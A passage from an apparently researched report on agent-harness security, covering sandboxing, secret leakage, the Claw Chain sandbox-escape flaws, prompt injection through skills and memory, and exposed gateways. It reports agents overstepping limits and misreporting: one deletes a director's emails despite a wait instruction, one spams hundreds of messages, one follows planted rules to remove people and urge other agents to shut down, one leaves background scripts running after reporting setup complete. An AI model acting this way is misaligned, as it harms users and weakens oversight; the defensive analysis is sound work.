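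But this sandbox is also off by default, and version 2.0 did not change that. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts more than 16,000 code contributions in the release and names security among the areas they touched, yet OpenClaw's own comparison with Hermes still listed "sandboxing off by default" in September. Rudolph also says the work on 2.0 began with making installation simpler. More newcomers can therefore get OpenClaw running, and those who keep the defaults get no isolation.

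An operator who enables OpenClaw's sandbox can apply it to every session or exempt the main one. With the exemption, group chats run in a container, while the operator's own conversation runs directly on the machine. This protects against other people in a chat, but not against a malicious web page that the agent reads for the operator. By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container unless the operator configures a separate one for each session.

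The gateway always stays outside the sandbox, and operators can let chosen tools run outside it too. OpenClaw calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" and presents it mainly as a way to limit damage when the model makes a mistake.

The sandbox may be off by default for convenience. The standard container image does not include Node.js, which some skills need, and installing software fails while the container has no network access. A new user who turned the sandbox on could find that several skills had stopped working and have little idea why.

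OpenClaw's later documentation describes a trusted gateway that holds the credentials, while commands run in a sandbox, on a paired device or on a temporary cloud machine. This separation is an advantage because a hostile command cannot directly read passwords stored on a different machine. However, if the sandbox is off and no other machine is set up, commands run on the same machine as the gateway.

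Hermes relies for isolation on its backends, the environments where it runs commands. The six interchangeable backends include the local machine, Docker, a remote machine over SSH, and the cloud services Modal and Daytona. Hermes's security policy, as OpenClaw quotes it, states that "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." By that standard, an operator who chooses the local backend has command checks but no security boundary around the agent beyond the operating system's ordinary user permissions. Nous Research's *Security* lists container isolation as one of eight layers, along with an optional limit on where the file-editing tools may write.

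The comparison between OpenClaw and Hermes comes from OpenClaw, which competes with Hermes. OpenClaw says the comparison is based on source code reviewed on August 27, 2026, not on a live attack test, so it can show how the two designs differ but not which resists attackers better.

OpenCode has no isolation. Its code uses the word "sandbox" for Git worktrees, which are separate working copies of a repository. Worktrees stop two agents from overwriting each other's changes, but a command run in one can still read the rest of the machine. OpenCode also takes snapshots of the project before and after each step, so the user can restore files that an agent has damaged, but snapshots cannot undo a file upload.

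Mistral Vibe, a lab-built harness, and Aider, a community one, have no sandbox. OpenHands is also a community harness, but it provides strong isolation.

### The cost of building a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues found that sandboxing through operating-system limits was among the features that took the most work to build in the code they read. A harness that builds its own sandbox needs several thousand lines of code, because Linux, macOS and Windows each require a different mechanism. Omnigent, a Databricks program that coordinates other companies' harnesses, had to repeat much of this work at its own level.

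Barbaste and colleagues conclude that building a sandbox is a choice rather than a result of a harness's size. In their April edition, the two largest harnesses were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems, but the larger July sample contradicted this apparent link. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither includes operating-system isolation. Hermes focuses on detecting hostile text and dangerous commands, and OpenCode on analysing the structure of shell commands before applying its rules.

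Reusing an existing sandbox takes much less work than writing one. Even the tiny Mini-SWE-Agent can run its commands through Docker, Singularity or Bubblewrap. Claude Code uses an open-source package that Anthropic publishes separately, and an extension for Pi uses the same package. The effort required could therefore reasonably explain why a volunteer project does not write its own sandbox, but it is a weaker explanation for offering none at all. Reusing a sandbox can still inconvenience users, and somebody has to help those whose tools no longer find their files or reach the network.

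### Isolation added by others

Some developers have tried to supply the isolation that OpenClaw leaves off. NanoClaw, an alternative harness, is designed to run its agents in containers. In his report on OpenClaw 2.0, Franzen judged that NanoClaw offers attackers fewer points of entry and may suit organisations that want a narrower boundary. His assessment covers the architecture and does not show how NanoClaw performs under attack.

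NVIDIA's NemoClaw uses OpenShell, a secure runtime that provides managed sandboxes. Operators can also select OpenShell within OpenClaw, which then connects to the sandbox over SSH. In the default "mirror" mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies the result back afterwards. In "remote" mode, it copies the workspace once and then works only on the copy in the sandbox.

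Mirror mode is convenient for an operator who edits the same files by hand, but it also copies any changes made by a hostile command back out of the sandbox. If the operator later runs an altered script outside the sandbox, the sandbox provides no protection. Remote mode does not copy changes back automatically, but the operator still has to decide which ones to trust before using them elsewhere.

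### The Claw Chain flaws

Using OpenShell also added code that could contain flaws. On May 15, 2026, the data-security company Cyera described four vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of which broke OpenShell's isolation. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives the following classes and severity scores.

| Flaw | Class | Severity | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Race condition when writing files | 9.6, critical | Files and settings outside the sandbox, which an attacker could change |
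| CVE-2026-44115 | Mismatch between the command check and the shell | 8.8, high | Environment variables, including API keys and tokens |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Privilege escalation | 7.8, high | Owner-level control of gateway settings and scheduled jobs |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Race condition when reading files | 7.7, high | Files outside the sandbox, including credentials |

In this kind of race condition, a file location can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The privilege escalation occurred because OpenClaw accepted a program's claim to be acting for the owner without checking it against the authenticated session.

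An attacker first needed to run code inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or prompt injection. The attacker could then combine the flaws to steal secrets, take control of the agent and make lasting changes to the host.

Cyera reported the flaws to the maintainers in April and dates the fixes to April 23, about three weeks before it published its findings. VPN Central's *OpenClaw Chain Vulnerabilities Expose Public AI Agent Servers to Attack* lists 2026.4.22 as the first safe version. Cyera did not report any attacks that used the flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover*. Cyera still advised operators to replace any key or token that OpenClaw's processes could reach.

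Cyera also cites about 65,000 or 180,000 OpenClaw servers reachable from the internet, depending on the search service used. The two file flaws probably affected far fewer, because OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default and, when turned on, uses Docker unless the operator selects something else. Cyera sells products for protecting company data from agents like OpenClaw, which gives it a reason to emphasise the larger numbers.

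The flaws mattered most to operators who had turned on the sandbox or restricted the agent to a list of permitted commands, because these operators were less safe than they had reason to believe. The sandbox escapes did not affect operators who had left the sandbox off. The flaw that exposed environment variables got around the list of permitted commands, but under OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval, an attacker who controlled the agent could have read those variables directly.

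### Pi's argument against partial protection

Claw Chain somewhat supports the Pi developers' view that users would mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary, and Claude Code's settings support it more strongly. A user who blocks a folder in a sandboxing menu could easily assume the agent can no longer read it. Names can also mislead users, as with OpenCode's worktrees or the folder that served as a "sandbox" in Shan and colleagues' tests.

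Still, a partial sandbox prevents some harm. With Claude Code's sandbox on, a badly written clean-up command cannot delete files in most of the user's home folder. Under Pi's defaults, the same command could delete anything the user can. Claude Code's sandbox also makes it harder for an injected shell command to send data to an unknown address. These protections work whether or not the user understands their limits.

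It is also easier to correct users' misunderstanding of what a sandbox covers than to make up for not having one. Anthropic lists the tools that run outside its sandbox, and a harness could show that list when a user turns the sandbox on. Few people may read the list, but Pi's warning has the same weakness, and users who miss it may assume that a popular coding agent already has some protection.

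A partial sandbox is worth having if other checks stay in place, but it can leave the user worse off if the harness or the user drops those checks and relies on the sandbox for something it does not cover. For example, Claude Code has a mode in which sandboxed commands can run without approval prompts, which makes any gap in the sandbox matter more. A user might also give an agent access to more accounts because a sandbox seems to make that safe.

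## How secrets are stored and how they leak

A sandbox protects a secret only if the secret is outside it. In ordinary use, the harness and its tools also copy secrets into places that weren't designed to hold them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how this leads to damage: someone gives the agent a key, software copies it, an attack or a mistake exposes it, and an outsider uses it. Careful design can prevent most of the copying.

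### One key through a harness

Suppose an operator wants OpenClaw to fetch invoices from a billing service and writes an API key for it into a configuration file. Any program running under the operator's account can read the file. The agent can also read it if its file tools or shell can reach the folder.

The script that downloads the invoices also needs the key, which the harness can supply through an environment variable. Any other command the harness starts with the same environment can then read the key, even if it doesn't need it.

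The key is still not in the model's context at this point. But if the script prints the key, perhaps because its author forgot to remove a debugging line, the harness returns it to the model with the rest of the script's output. Every later request that includes this part of the conversation sends the key to the provider.

The key also gets written to disk. The harness saves the conversation, including the key, as a transcript so that the user can resume it. A log may record the key inside a web address or an error message. A harness that keeps notes for future sessions may copy the key into a memory file, and the key can return to the model's context weeks later. A backup of the harness's folder copies all these files.

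| Place | Who can read the key | What can remove or mask it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Programs under the operator's account, often including the agent | OpenClaw can store a reference instead |
| Process environment | Commands the harness starts | Gemini CLI removes suspicious variables; OpenClaw and Hermes can supply a placeholder |
| Model context | The model, and anyone who can get it to repeat the key | OpenClaw can collect a key through a masked prompt outside the conversation |
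| Request to the provider | The provider | Keeping the key out of the context |
| Transcript | Anyone with access to the files | OpenClaw masks known patterns |
| Log | Anyone with access to the files | OpenClaw masks known patterns and the exact keys it has loaded |
| Memory file | Later sessions, and anyone with access to the files | Codex redacts secrets; Gemini CLI asks the user to review new memories |
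| Backup | Whoever holds the copy | The operator has to delete or protect it |

Redaction is a weak safeguard once a secret has reached the conversation, because a filter that looks for familiar formats will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, operators cannot switch off redaction of logs and transcripts and can add patterns for their own tokens, but transcripts can include pasted secrets, file contents and command output.

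OpenClaw advises operators to assume that anything in its data folder may contain secrets. The folder holds messaging logins, tokens for connected services, transcripts, and copies of files that the agent used in a sandbox. Version 2.0 moved transcripts into an SQLite database but kept the earlier transcript files as archives. A key that an operator deletes from the current configuration may still be in those archives.

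OpenClaw can also obtain keys without the operator typing them in. Pogorelec reports that guided setup in version 2.0 scans the machine for existing AI logins and API keys, then tests the chosen one before saving it. This spares newcomers a confusing step, but they may not realise that an agent now also uses a login they created for another program.

### OpenClaw's move from plain files to references

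OpenClaw originally kept its API keys in one plaintext file that every skill could read, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*. Early in 2026, a campaign of malicious skills targeted that file. Auth0, which sells login services, favours giving an agent limited permissions instead of the owner's keys.

Samer's *OpenClaw v2026.2.26 Ships Secrets Management, Thread-Bound ACP Agents, and Agent Routing CLI* describes the release's new commands for finding plaintext keys and moving them out of configuration files. The configuration file can then hold a secret reference, which names a source and the entry to look up there. The source can be an environment variable, a separate file or a password manager such as 1Password or Bitwarden. The gateway looks up the references when it starts and keeps the keys in memory, so a password manager that later goes offline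 does not interrupt the agent's work.

Replacing a key with a reference protects it only if no plaintext copy remains where the agent can access it. OpenClaw's *Secrets management*, in a pre-2.0 edition, made references optional for each credential and warned that backups and copied configuration files stay sensitive. The newer OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* keeps the same standard, under which the move to references is finished only after the operator has cleared leftover keys from configuration files, databases and generated files, and run an audit command that finds none. Some credentials, such as login tokens that change regularly, cannot use references and need other protection.

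The new system also had faults. In March, the vendor AgentLair (2026) described a case in which a routine update replaced a reference to an environment variable with the key itself and saved the key in the configuration file. A user who had followed the advice would have had a plaintext key again without knowing it. GitLab lists a separate flaw, with a severity of 6.5, in versions before 2026.3.22. It exposed sensitive information to people who had some access to the system but should not have seen that information. GitLab classes the flaw partly as a failure to remove sensitive information before storing or sending it.

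### The local store in version 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0 introduced a store for secrets on the gateway's machine. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, says that OpenClaw does not encrypt the stored secrets. OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes the store as an SQLite file that only the owner's account can read, and recommends an external vault for operators who need stronger protection.

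Encryption would mainly help if someone obtained the file without the key, for example from a backup. It would help less against malware running under the operator's account, because the gateway has to unlock the file without a person present, and the malware could often unlock it the same way. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects a stolen computer that is switched off but not a copy of the file that the owner has uploaded elsewhere.

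OpenClaw's secret store has two kinds of entry, "protected" and "agent-readable", and saving a key as agent-readable removes most of the protection. Operators cannot display a protected key again after saving it, and OpenClaw leaves it out of everything the agent can read. Commands that run on the gateway's machine receive agent-readable keys in plaintext, so the agent can print, send or save them.

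The agent can also request a new key while working. It states which key it needs and why, and the operator types the key into a masked field. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* explains that the key goes directly into the store without entering the chat, the transcript or the model's context. TechSpot counts these masked requests and an optional 1Password connection among the release's big security improvements.

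A protected key still has to reach the service that accepts it. OpenClaw can handle this with an egress proxy, a program that outgoing web requests pass through:

1. The operator saves the billing key as a protected entry and names the exact web host that may receive it.
2. OpenClaw starts the invoice script with an encrypted placeholder instead of the key.
3. The script sends its request, including the placeholder, to the proxy.
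4. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. It refuses any other destination.

If a malicious web page causes the agent to try to send its environment variables to a stranger, the proxy blocks the request. A command that bypasses the proxy can send only the placeholder, which is useless outside the gateway.

However, the proxy is off by default and covers only commands that run on the gateway's machine. Sandboxed commands, commands on remote devices, and harnesses such as Claude Code that run inside OpenClaw receive neither keys from the store nor placeholders. An operator who turns on the sandbox therefore has to find another way to give sandboxed commands their keys, and the obvious ways put the real keys inside the sandbox.

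OpenClaw also warns that an approved service may return the key to the agent in its reply. The proxy has no way to check whether the operator wanted a particular request to the billing service, so an agent that cannot read the key can still use it to delete the invoices.

OpenClaw also uses placeholders for the model provider's API keys if the operator has set up those keys as references. The placeholders work without the optional proxy and keep the real keys out of most logs and error messages. The real keys are still in the gateway's memory, where code running in the gateway's process might read them.

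### What other harnesses do

Hermes has a comparable proxy, also optional, which Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* calls a "credential-injection firewall". Tools in Docker receive stand-in tokens, and a program on the host machine inserts the real ones. OpenClaw acknowledges this in its comparison of the two projects and says neither proxy can replace isolation. Hermes's proxy covers tools inside containers, which OpenClaw's general proxy does not.

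Gemini CLI removes environment variables that look like secrets, without any setup. Barbaste and colleagues found that it looks for names containing words such as TOKEN, SECRET, KEY or AUTH, along with others on a fixed list, and recognises GitHub tokens by their value, whatever the variable's name. A password in a variable whose name doesn't suggest a secret could still get through, and a command that legitimately needs a key may stop working. These findings date from July 2026. Gemini CLI's successor is closed, so outsiders cannot check in the same way whether it does this too.

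Codex concentrates on keeping secrets out of its memory files. It goes through recent sessions for facts worth keeping, redacts secrets and saves the results in a database. A second agent, which has no network access, then organises them into files for later sessions. Codex adds these memories to new conversations, so without redaction one exposed key could go to the provider repeatedly. Gemini CLI instead puts proposed memories into an inbox for the user to review. A careful user might notice a key there, but people who approve nearly every command without reading it may not read their memories closely either.

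OpenCode asks for the user's approval before the agent reads a .env file, so the user can stop an unnecessary read while the key is still only on disk. But many programs load their own .env file when they start, and OpenCode lets the agent start programs inside the project without asking. If such a program prints the key, the key reaches the model anyway.

Lab-built harnesses can also keep their own login credentials in the operating system's keychain, an encrypted store that unlocks when the user logs in. Claude Code does this on macOS, but on Linux it uses an ordinary file with restricted permissions. Codex can use either the system's credential store or a plain file. AgentLair notes that a keychain protects a key in storage but not after a program has loaded it.

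Storing secrets in a vault does not protect them from an agent that can retrieve them. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* warns that an agent with shell access can fetch a secret from Amazon's own vault and receive it in plaintext. AWS offers a skill that teaches agents to use references to secrets instead. The skill is only advice in the prompt, so an injected instruction could override it. An operator who wants a firm limit has to withdraw the agent's permission to fetch the plaintext.

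### Leaks in published skills

Even a well-configured harness can leak a key through a skill that handles it carelessly. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, on February 12, 2026.

Automatic searches of the code and instructions narrowed the sample to 3,156 skills that might mishandle secrets. The researchers ran each of these in a container with Claude Code and traceable fake keys. They gave the agent a normal task in three runs, then did three more in which they also planted hostile text in material the skill would read. A skill stayed under suspicion if it showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or at least one hostile run.

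This left 1,427 skills for three researchers to check by hand. They cleared 907, mostly because those skills had openly stated that they would send a key to a service and needed to do so. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 separate issues. The researchers judged 83 of these skills deliberately malicious and put the problems in the other 437 down to carelessness. Those 437 skills accounted for 1,371 issues:

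| Careless practice | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing or logging secrets | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing secrets into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passing secrets insecurely, for example on the command line | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving secrets in temporary files or command history | 5 | 5 |

Printing and logging made up 73.5% of the careless issues. A developer who prints a login token while testing an ordinary program usually sees it only on their own screen, but an agent harness passes the same output to the model. For example, one skill for Google Workspace printed an access token and the refresh token used to renew it, so anyone who could question the agent afterwards could ask for them.

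Chen and colleagues also found that 76.3% of the affected skills could be understood only by reading the instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass on a user's key, while the code determined where it went. A conventional scanner that searches code for keys would miss many such cases. It should do better with keys written directly into the code, though developers had published those too. In about 72% of the cases where keys were written into the code, the project's history showed signs that the developer had used an AI coding assistant. The researchers suggest that these assistants spread bad habits, but they give no rate for comparable skills written without AI, so the 72% figure cannot show that AI made the problem worse.

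The overall rate of 3.1% may be too low, because the code analysis did not follow a secret from one variable to another and covered only Python and JavaScript in detail. The rate also comes from one marketplace and may not hold for ClawHub.

The claim that 89.6% of the affected skills leak during normal execution needs more caution. The researchers classified 237 of the 520 as behaving normally in ordinary use and leaking when the agent encountered hostile text. These skills are still unsafe, but an attacker must first get hostile text to the agent.

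The researchers reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which responded within 48 hours. SkillsMP removed the 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with keys written into the files. The researchers give no such figure for the much larger group of skills that print secrets. They also found that more than 50 forks, which are independent copies maintained by other people, still contained keys deleted from the original project. Deleting a key from the original does not remove it from these copies, so the owner has to cancel the key and create a new one.

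Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognisable keys from a program's output before the model sees it. This would address the most common problem without waiting for hundreds of skill authors to fix their code. It would also protect users of forks that nobody maintains.

### An evaluation of keys kept in a vault

Masking would be less important if neither the agent nor its scripts ever held the key. Kenney and four colleagues, all Corvic employees, tested a commercial system built this way, Corvic Security Vault. The agent chooses a connector, a named link to an online service. The platform adds the key after the request leaves the agent's environment, and sends each key only to the host configured for it.

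They ran two experiments on September 27, 2026, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, an American source of economic data. They wrote down the safe outcome for each check in advance. The GitHub request had to succeed, because otherwise a system with no network access would have looked secure.

The request succeeded even though the code that sent it contained no key. The researchers found no key among 20 environment variables, at 12 common storage locations or in the version of the request visible to the code. They sent requests to three services that repeat whatever they receive, and none returned a key. OpenAI's service, which neither connector covered, rejected their requests because they included no login. Two addresses where cloud machines can often get credentials did not respond. All 16 checks had the expected result.

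The FRED connector did not work. The platform sent the key in the wrong part of the request, so FRED rejected the request. The researchers treated this as a functional fault and left it out of the 16 security checks. Nothing leaked, but a frustrated user might well paste the key into the chat to finish the task.

The results show that the design can work, at least for one connector under friendly conditions. Kenney and colleagues did not test prompt injection, requests that a website redirects elsewhere, or an approved service that turns hostile, and they did not check how the vault encrypts stored keys. Their 16 checks are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

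They also scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. In their judgment, a vault reduces the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, and the risk from indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12. The risk from a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These are a vendor's estimates, not measurements, but the order is plausible. A key that can only read invoices limits the damage even if the agent follows a stranger's instructions, and many services let customers create such keys without buying a vault.

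### Public leaks

Some of the best-known leaks of 2026 happened without a model revealing a key. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted many OpenClaw users early in the year. In early February, the security company Wiz reported that outsiders could read and change Moltbook's database because the developers had not set up the necessary access rules. The database contained about 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which included keys for other services. About 17,000 people owned these agents, so the number of people affected was much smaller than the number of tokens. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz. No setting in OpenClaw could have protected the tokens, because they were stored on Moltbook's servers.

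A flaw in OpenClaw itself, CVE-2026-25253, exposed the gateway token, which works as a password for controlling the gateway. If a user opened a malicious link, the browser interface could send this token to an attacker, who could then run commands through the agent. Gateways that listened only on the machine's internal address were vulnerable too, because the user's own browser made the connection. OpenClaw Hunt, an unofficial site, lists the severity as 8.8. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in release 2026.1.29, but updating does not cancel a stolen token.

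Information-stealing malware can take secrets even if the harness has no flaw, by searching an infected computer for files that often contain passwords and sending them to the attacker. In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that such malware had taken a victim's OpenClaw files, including the gateway token, the device's private key and the agent's notes about its owner. The malware had no feature specific to OpenClaw and collected the files in a general search. Version 2.0's store would offer limited protection, since malware running under the operator's account can read any file that account can read. Keys in an external vault would be harder to collect, provided the vault's password was not in the same folder.

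Lab-built harnesses have also exposed keys and files. Check Point, another security company, reported in February 2026 that a malicious project's settings could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, along with the user's Anthropic API key, before the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in version 2.0.65. An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-55284, let Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without approval because the list of safe commands was too broad. In July 2025, Google fixed a flaw in Gemini CLI that let a malicious project run hidden commands and steal environment variables.

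In both the Claude Code flaw that Check Point reported and OpenClaw's gateway token flaw, the program sent a secret to an address that an outsider had chosen, before the user had agreed to it. OpenClaw now ignores provider keys and many server addresses in a project's .env file, so a downloaded project cannot use that file to redirect OpenClaw's traffic or substitute an attacker's account. A stolen Anthropic key lets an attacker run up charges and use anything else at Anthropic that the key gives access to, while a stolen gateway token can give control of an agent with access to the owner's files, messages and other accounts.

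## Who can instruct an agent, and what it does unattended

If the operator lets outsiders message an agent, they can misuse it without a stolen token or a software flaw. In its description of common failures, OpenClaw says most are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The risk grows when an agent works unattended, because the operator may learn of a bad request only after the agent has carried it out.

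### One trust boundary per gateway

Steinberger's rule is one trusted person per agent. OpenClaw's documentation is a little looser and supports one trust boundary per gateway, which can be a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent can still use its powers, so a colleague can ask it for the operator's mail.

People who don't trust each other need separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally under different operating-system accounts or on different machines. Separate agents on the same gateway are not enough, because by default an agent running outside the sandbox can read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Putting one agent in a sandbox limits what that agent can look up, but the others can still read its transcripts.

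In an upgrade note, OpenClaw tells operators of shared gateways to review this access, because leaving the settings out "now" allows it. An operator who had never changed the settings could therefore widen the agents' access just by upgrading. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports about this default without action because they consider everyone on one gateway to be inside the same boundary already. That follows from the rule, but a family that has set up one agent per person may not know about the rule.

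Different users' conversations with a single agent can also mix. The United Nations University (UNU) encountered this problem when adapting OpenClaw for organisations. Its *from laptop to organization deploying openclaw at scale without forking it* warns that the default session mode puts all conversations into one shared context, where one user's history, files and API keys become visible to another. OpenClaw's security documentation describes a way to isolate direct-message sessions, but the operator has to know to look for it.

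### Controls on senders

Since a sender gets so much power, the choice of senders is the most important access decision an operator makes. OpenClaw offers four modes for direct messages:

- "pairing" requires the operator to approve a new sender;
- "allowlist" admits only the accounts the operator has listed;
- "open" admits anyone;
- "disabled" turns direct messages off.

In group chats, the operator can list the groups where the agent may act and have it respond only when someone mentions it.

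These controls work only if OpenClaw identifies the sender correctly. On many services, people can change their display name, but their account number stays the same. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports that an automated code review found the same weakness in how five channel adapters, including those for Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams, identified senders on the allowlist.

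Even a correct allowlist controls only who can start the agent working, not whose words the model reads. A stranger's text can still arrive in an email or on a web page. In OpenClaw's shared sessions, when one colleague addresses a message to another, the agent doesn't reply, but it reads the message as context on its next turn.

### Shared sessions

OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes how several people can work with the same agent. Each session has a creator, a current owner and a list of participants. Colleagues can see who is online, watch each other type and take over each other's work.

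The same documentation calls the ownership labels, sidebar visibility and presence indicators "usability features, not security boundaries". Roles do restrict what a person can do through the interface. For example, only a session's creator or an administrator can archive it. But anyone who can operate the agent can make it do anything it can do, so a colleague who can't open a file through the interface may be able to get its contents by asking the agent.

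Draft sessions have a similar limit. They stay out of colleagues' sidebars until the creator publishes them, but administrators can always see them. OpenClaw describes drafts as a coordination feature.

A session's creator or an administrator can also make the session public. Anyone with the link can then read the conversation, including messages added later, without signing in. OpenClaw leaves tool results and file downloads out of the public view but includes summaries of what the tools did. If the agent repeats a customer's address in its answer, the address becomes public. Turning off public access stops further reading but doesn't remove copies that visitors have saved.

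Shared sessions can also make it hard to tell afterwards who asked for what. If one person adds instructions while the agent is working on another's request, OpenClaw may merge them into a single turn. Its participant history then records that both people contributed, but not who wrote which words.

These limits may matter little for a small team whose members already share files and accounts. But if a company connects one agent to both payroll and customer support, support staff could use the agent to reach payroll data.

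### Gateways reachable from the internet

OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted SSH tunnel for connecting to the gateway remotely. Some operators have instead put their gateways directly on the internet, where scanning companies can find and count them.

Censys and SecurityScorecard produced most of the early figures for exposed OpenClaw instances. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the first. Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* cites a SecurityScorecard figure, and The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* cites a much higher one from the same company. longform.social gives a later Censys count, and AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public catalogue of exposed gateways.

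| Count by | Date in 2026 | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Web pages titled with either of two earlier names of the software |
| SecurityScorecard | February 9 | About 42,900 | Unique network addresses with an exposed control panel |
| SecurityScorecard | February | More than 135,000 | "Instances", as reported by The Register |
| Censys | March 31 | 63,070 | Live services recognised by how they respond |
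| Cyera | May | About 65,000 or 180,000 | Results from two search services |
| Public catalogue | Not stated | 250,586 | Entries, each with its login status and known flaws |

These figures can't be added, because the services scan the same internet and many gateways will appear in several counts. The widely repeated figure of 245,000 is the sum of Cyera's two numbers. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* correctly presents them as a range from 65,000 to 180,000.

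The longform.social article reports that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, but it compares counts from two different services, SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and Censys's 63,070. Censys's own counts nearly tripled between January and the end of March. Part of that rise may come from a change of method, since the January search looked only for the names Clawdbot and Moltbot and would have missed any page that already used the name OpenClaw.

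Attackers also can't necessarily use every gateway they can reach. Censys found that most of the gateways it saw in January still required a token. In SecurityScorecard's February data, about 15,200 of the 42,900 addresses, or 35%, appeared to have a flaw that would let an attacker run code. The rest could still have had a weak password or an undiscovered flaw.

A gateway that cannot be reached from the internet is not necessarily safe either. As longform.social points out, closing it off removes it from the counts of exposed gateways without changing what the agent can do. Messages still arrive through Telegram or email, and the gateway token flaw that OpenClaw fixed in January also affected gateways that scans could not detect.

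### Scheduled runs, memory and sub-agents

OpenClaw can start work without a new message from anyone. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it did so in February. A "heartbeat" prompted the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a fixed reply, which the gateway discarded. Scheduled jobs, such as a news summary at seven each morning, ran at chosen times and could use a separate session.

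Unattended work needs more exact instructions than a conversation. In the later version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues report telling an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when a message was dealt with. The researchers had it keep track of its replies, and eventually limited it to unread mail. A person at the keyboard would probably have noticed the second reply to the same message, but an agent running on a schedule could have sent many more before anyone looked.

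Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest, then gave it access to iMessage, which the digest didn't need. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

Scheduled jobs can also fail silently. Many of the researchers' scheduled jobs did not run until an OpenClaw update on February 10. An operator who relies on an agent to watch for a problem may assume there is none when the agent sends no alert.

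Persistent memory carries the effects of one conversation into the next. OpenClaw's agents keep a long-term memory file and daily notes, and can rewrite both, along with their own standing instructions. This lets an operator correct an agent once instead of repeatedly, but it also gives other people a lasting influence. In one test, a researcher who didn't own the agent persuaded it to save a link to a shared set of rules, and then changed the rules. The agent followed the new rules, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from a chat server. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked. Taking that researcher off the list of senders would have left the link in the agent's memory.

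An agent can also start sub-agents, which work in their own sessions. OpenClaw's current version records an owner for each visible sub-agent session. The person who requested the sub-agent usually becomes the owner if they own the original session. If a scheduled job or other automatic process starts the sub-agent, OpenClaw records the requesting agent as the owner, so a colleague who later checks who is responsible for the session will see a program's name.

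### Stopping an agent

In February 2026, a director at Meta named Yue connected OpenClaw to a large inbox. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) quotes the request: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. The larger inbox held so much text that OpenClaw had to summarise the earlier conversation to stay within the model's limit. The summary left out the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails.

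Yue's messages from a phone, shown in a screenshot that Willison published, didn't stop the agent, and Yue had to run to the computer. A request to stop typed into the chat is more text for the model to interpret, and it may have to wait in the gateway's queue while the agent finishes what it is doing. A stop command that the harness carries out doesn't depend on the model. Yue would have been safer still with an agent that could read mail but not delete it, because summarizing the conversation can't remove a limit set outside it.

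In OpenClaw's current shared sessions, people with write access can stop sessions they created or own. If an administrator removes someone from a session, OpenClaw ends the work that person started there, including its commands and sub-agents. If an administrator instead edits the definition of a role, the new limits apply only from the next message, so removing the person or lowering their role is faster.

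Programs that an agent starts may keep running after the conversation ends. One of Shapira and colleagues' agents, asked to monitor a file, started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly answered that resources would be wasted and the processes would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running. To be sure that an agent has stopped, an operator also needs to check for background programs and scheduled jobs.

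Operators may also misjudge whether an agent needs stopping. In the same study, an owner saw two agents replying to each other endlessly and shut one down, not realizing that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Limits in lab-built products

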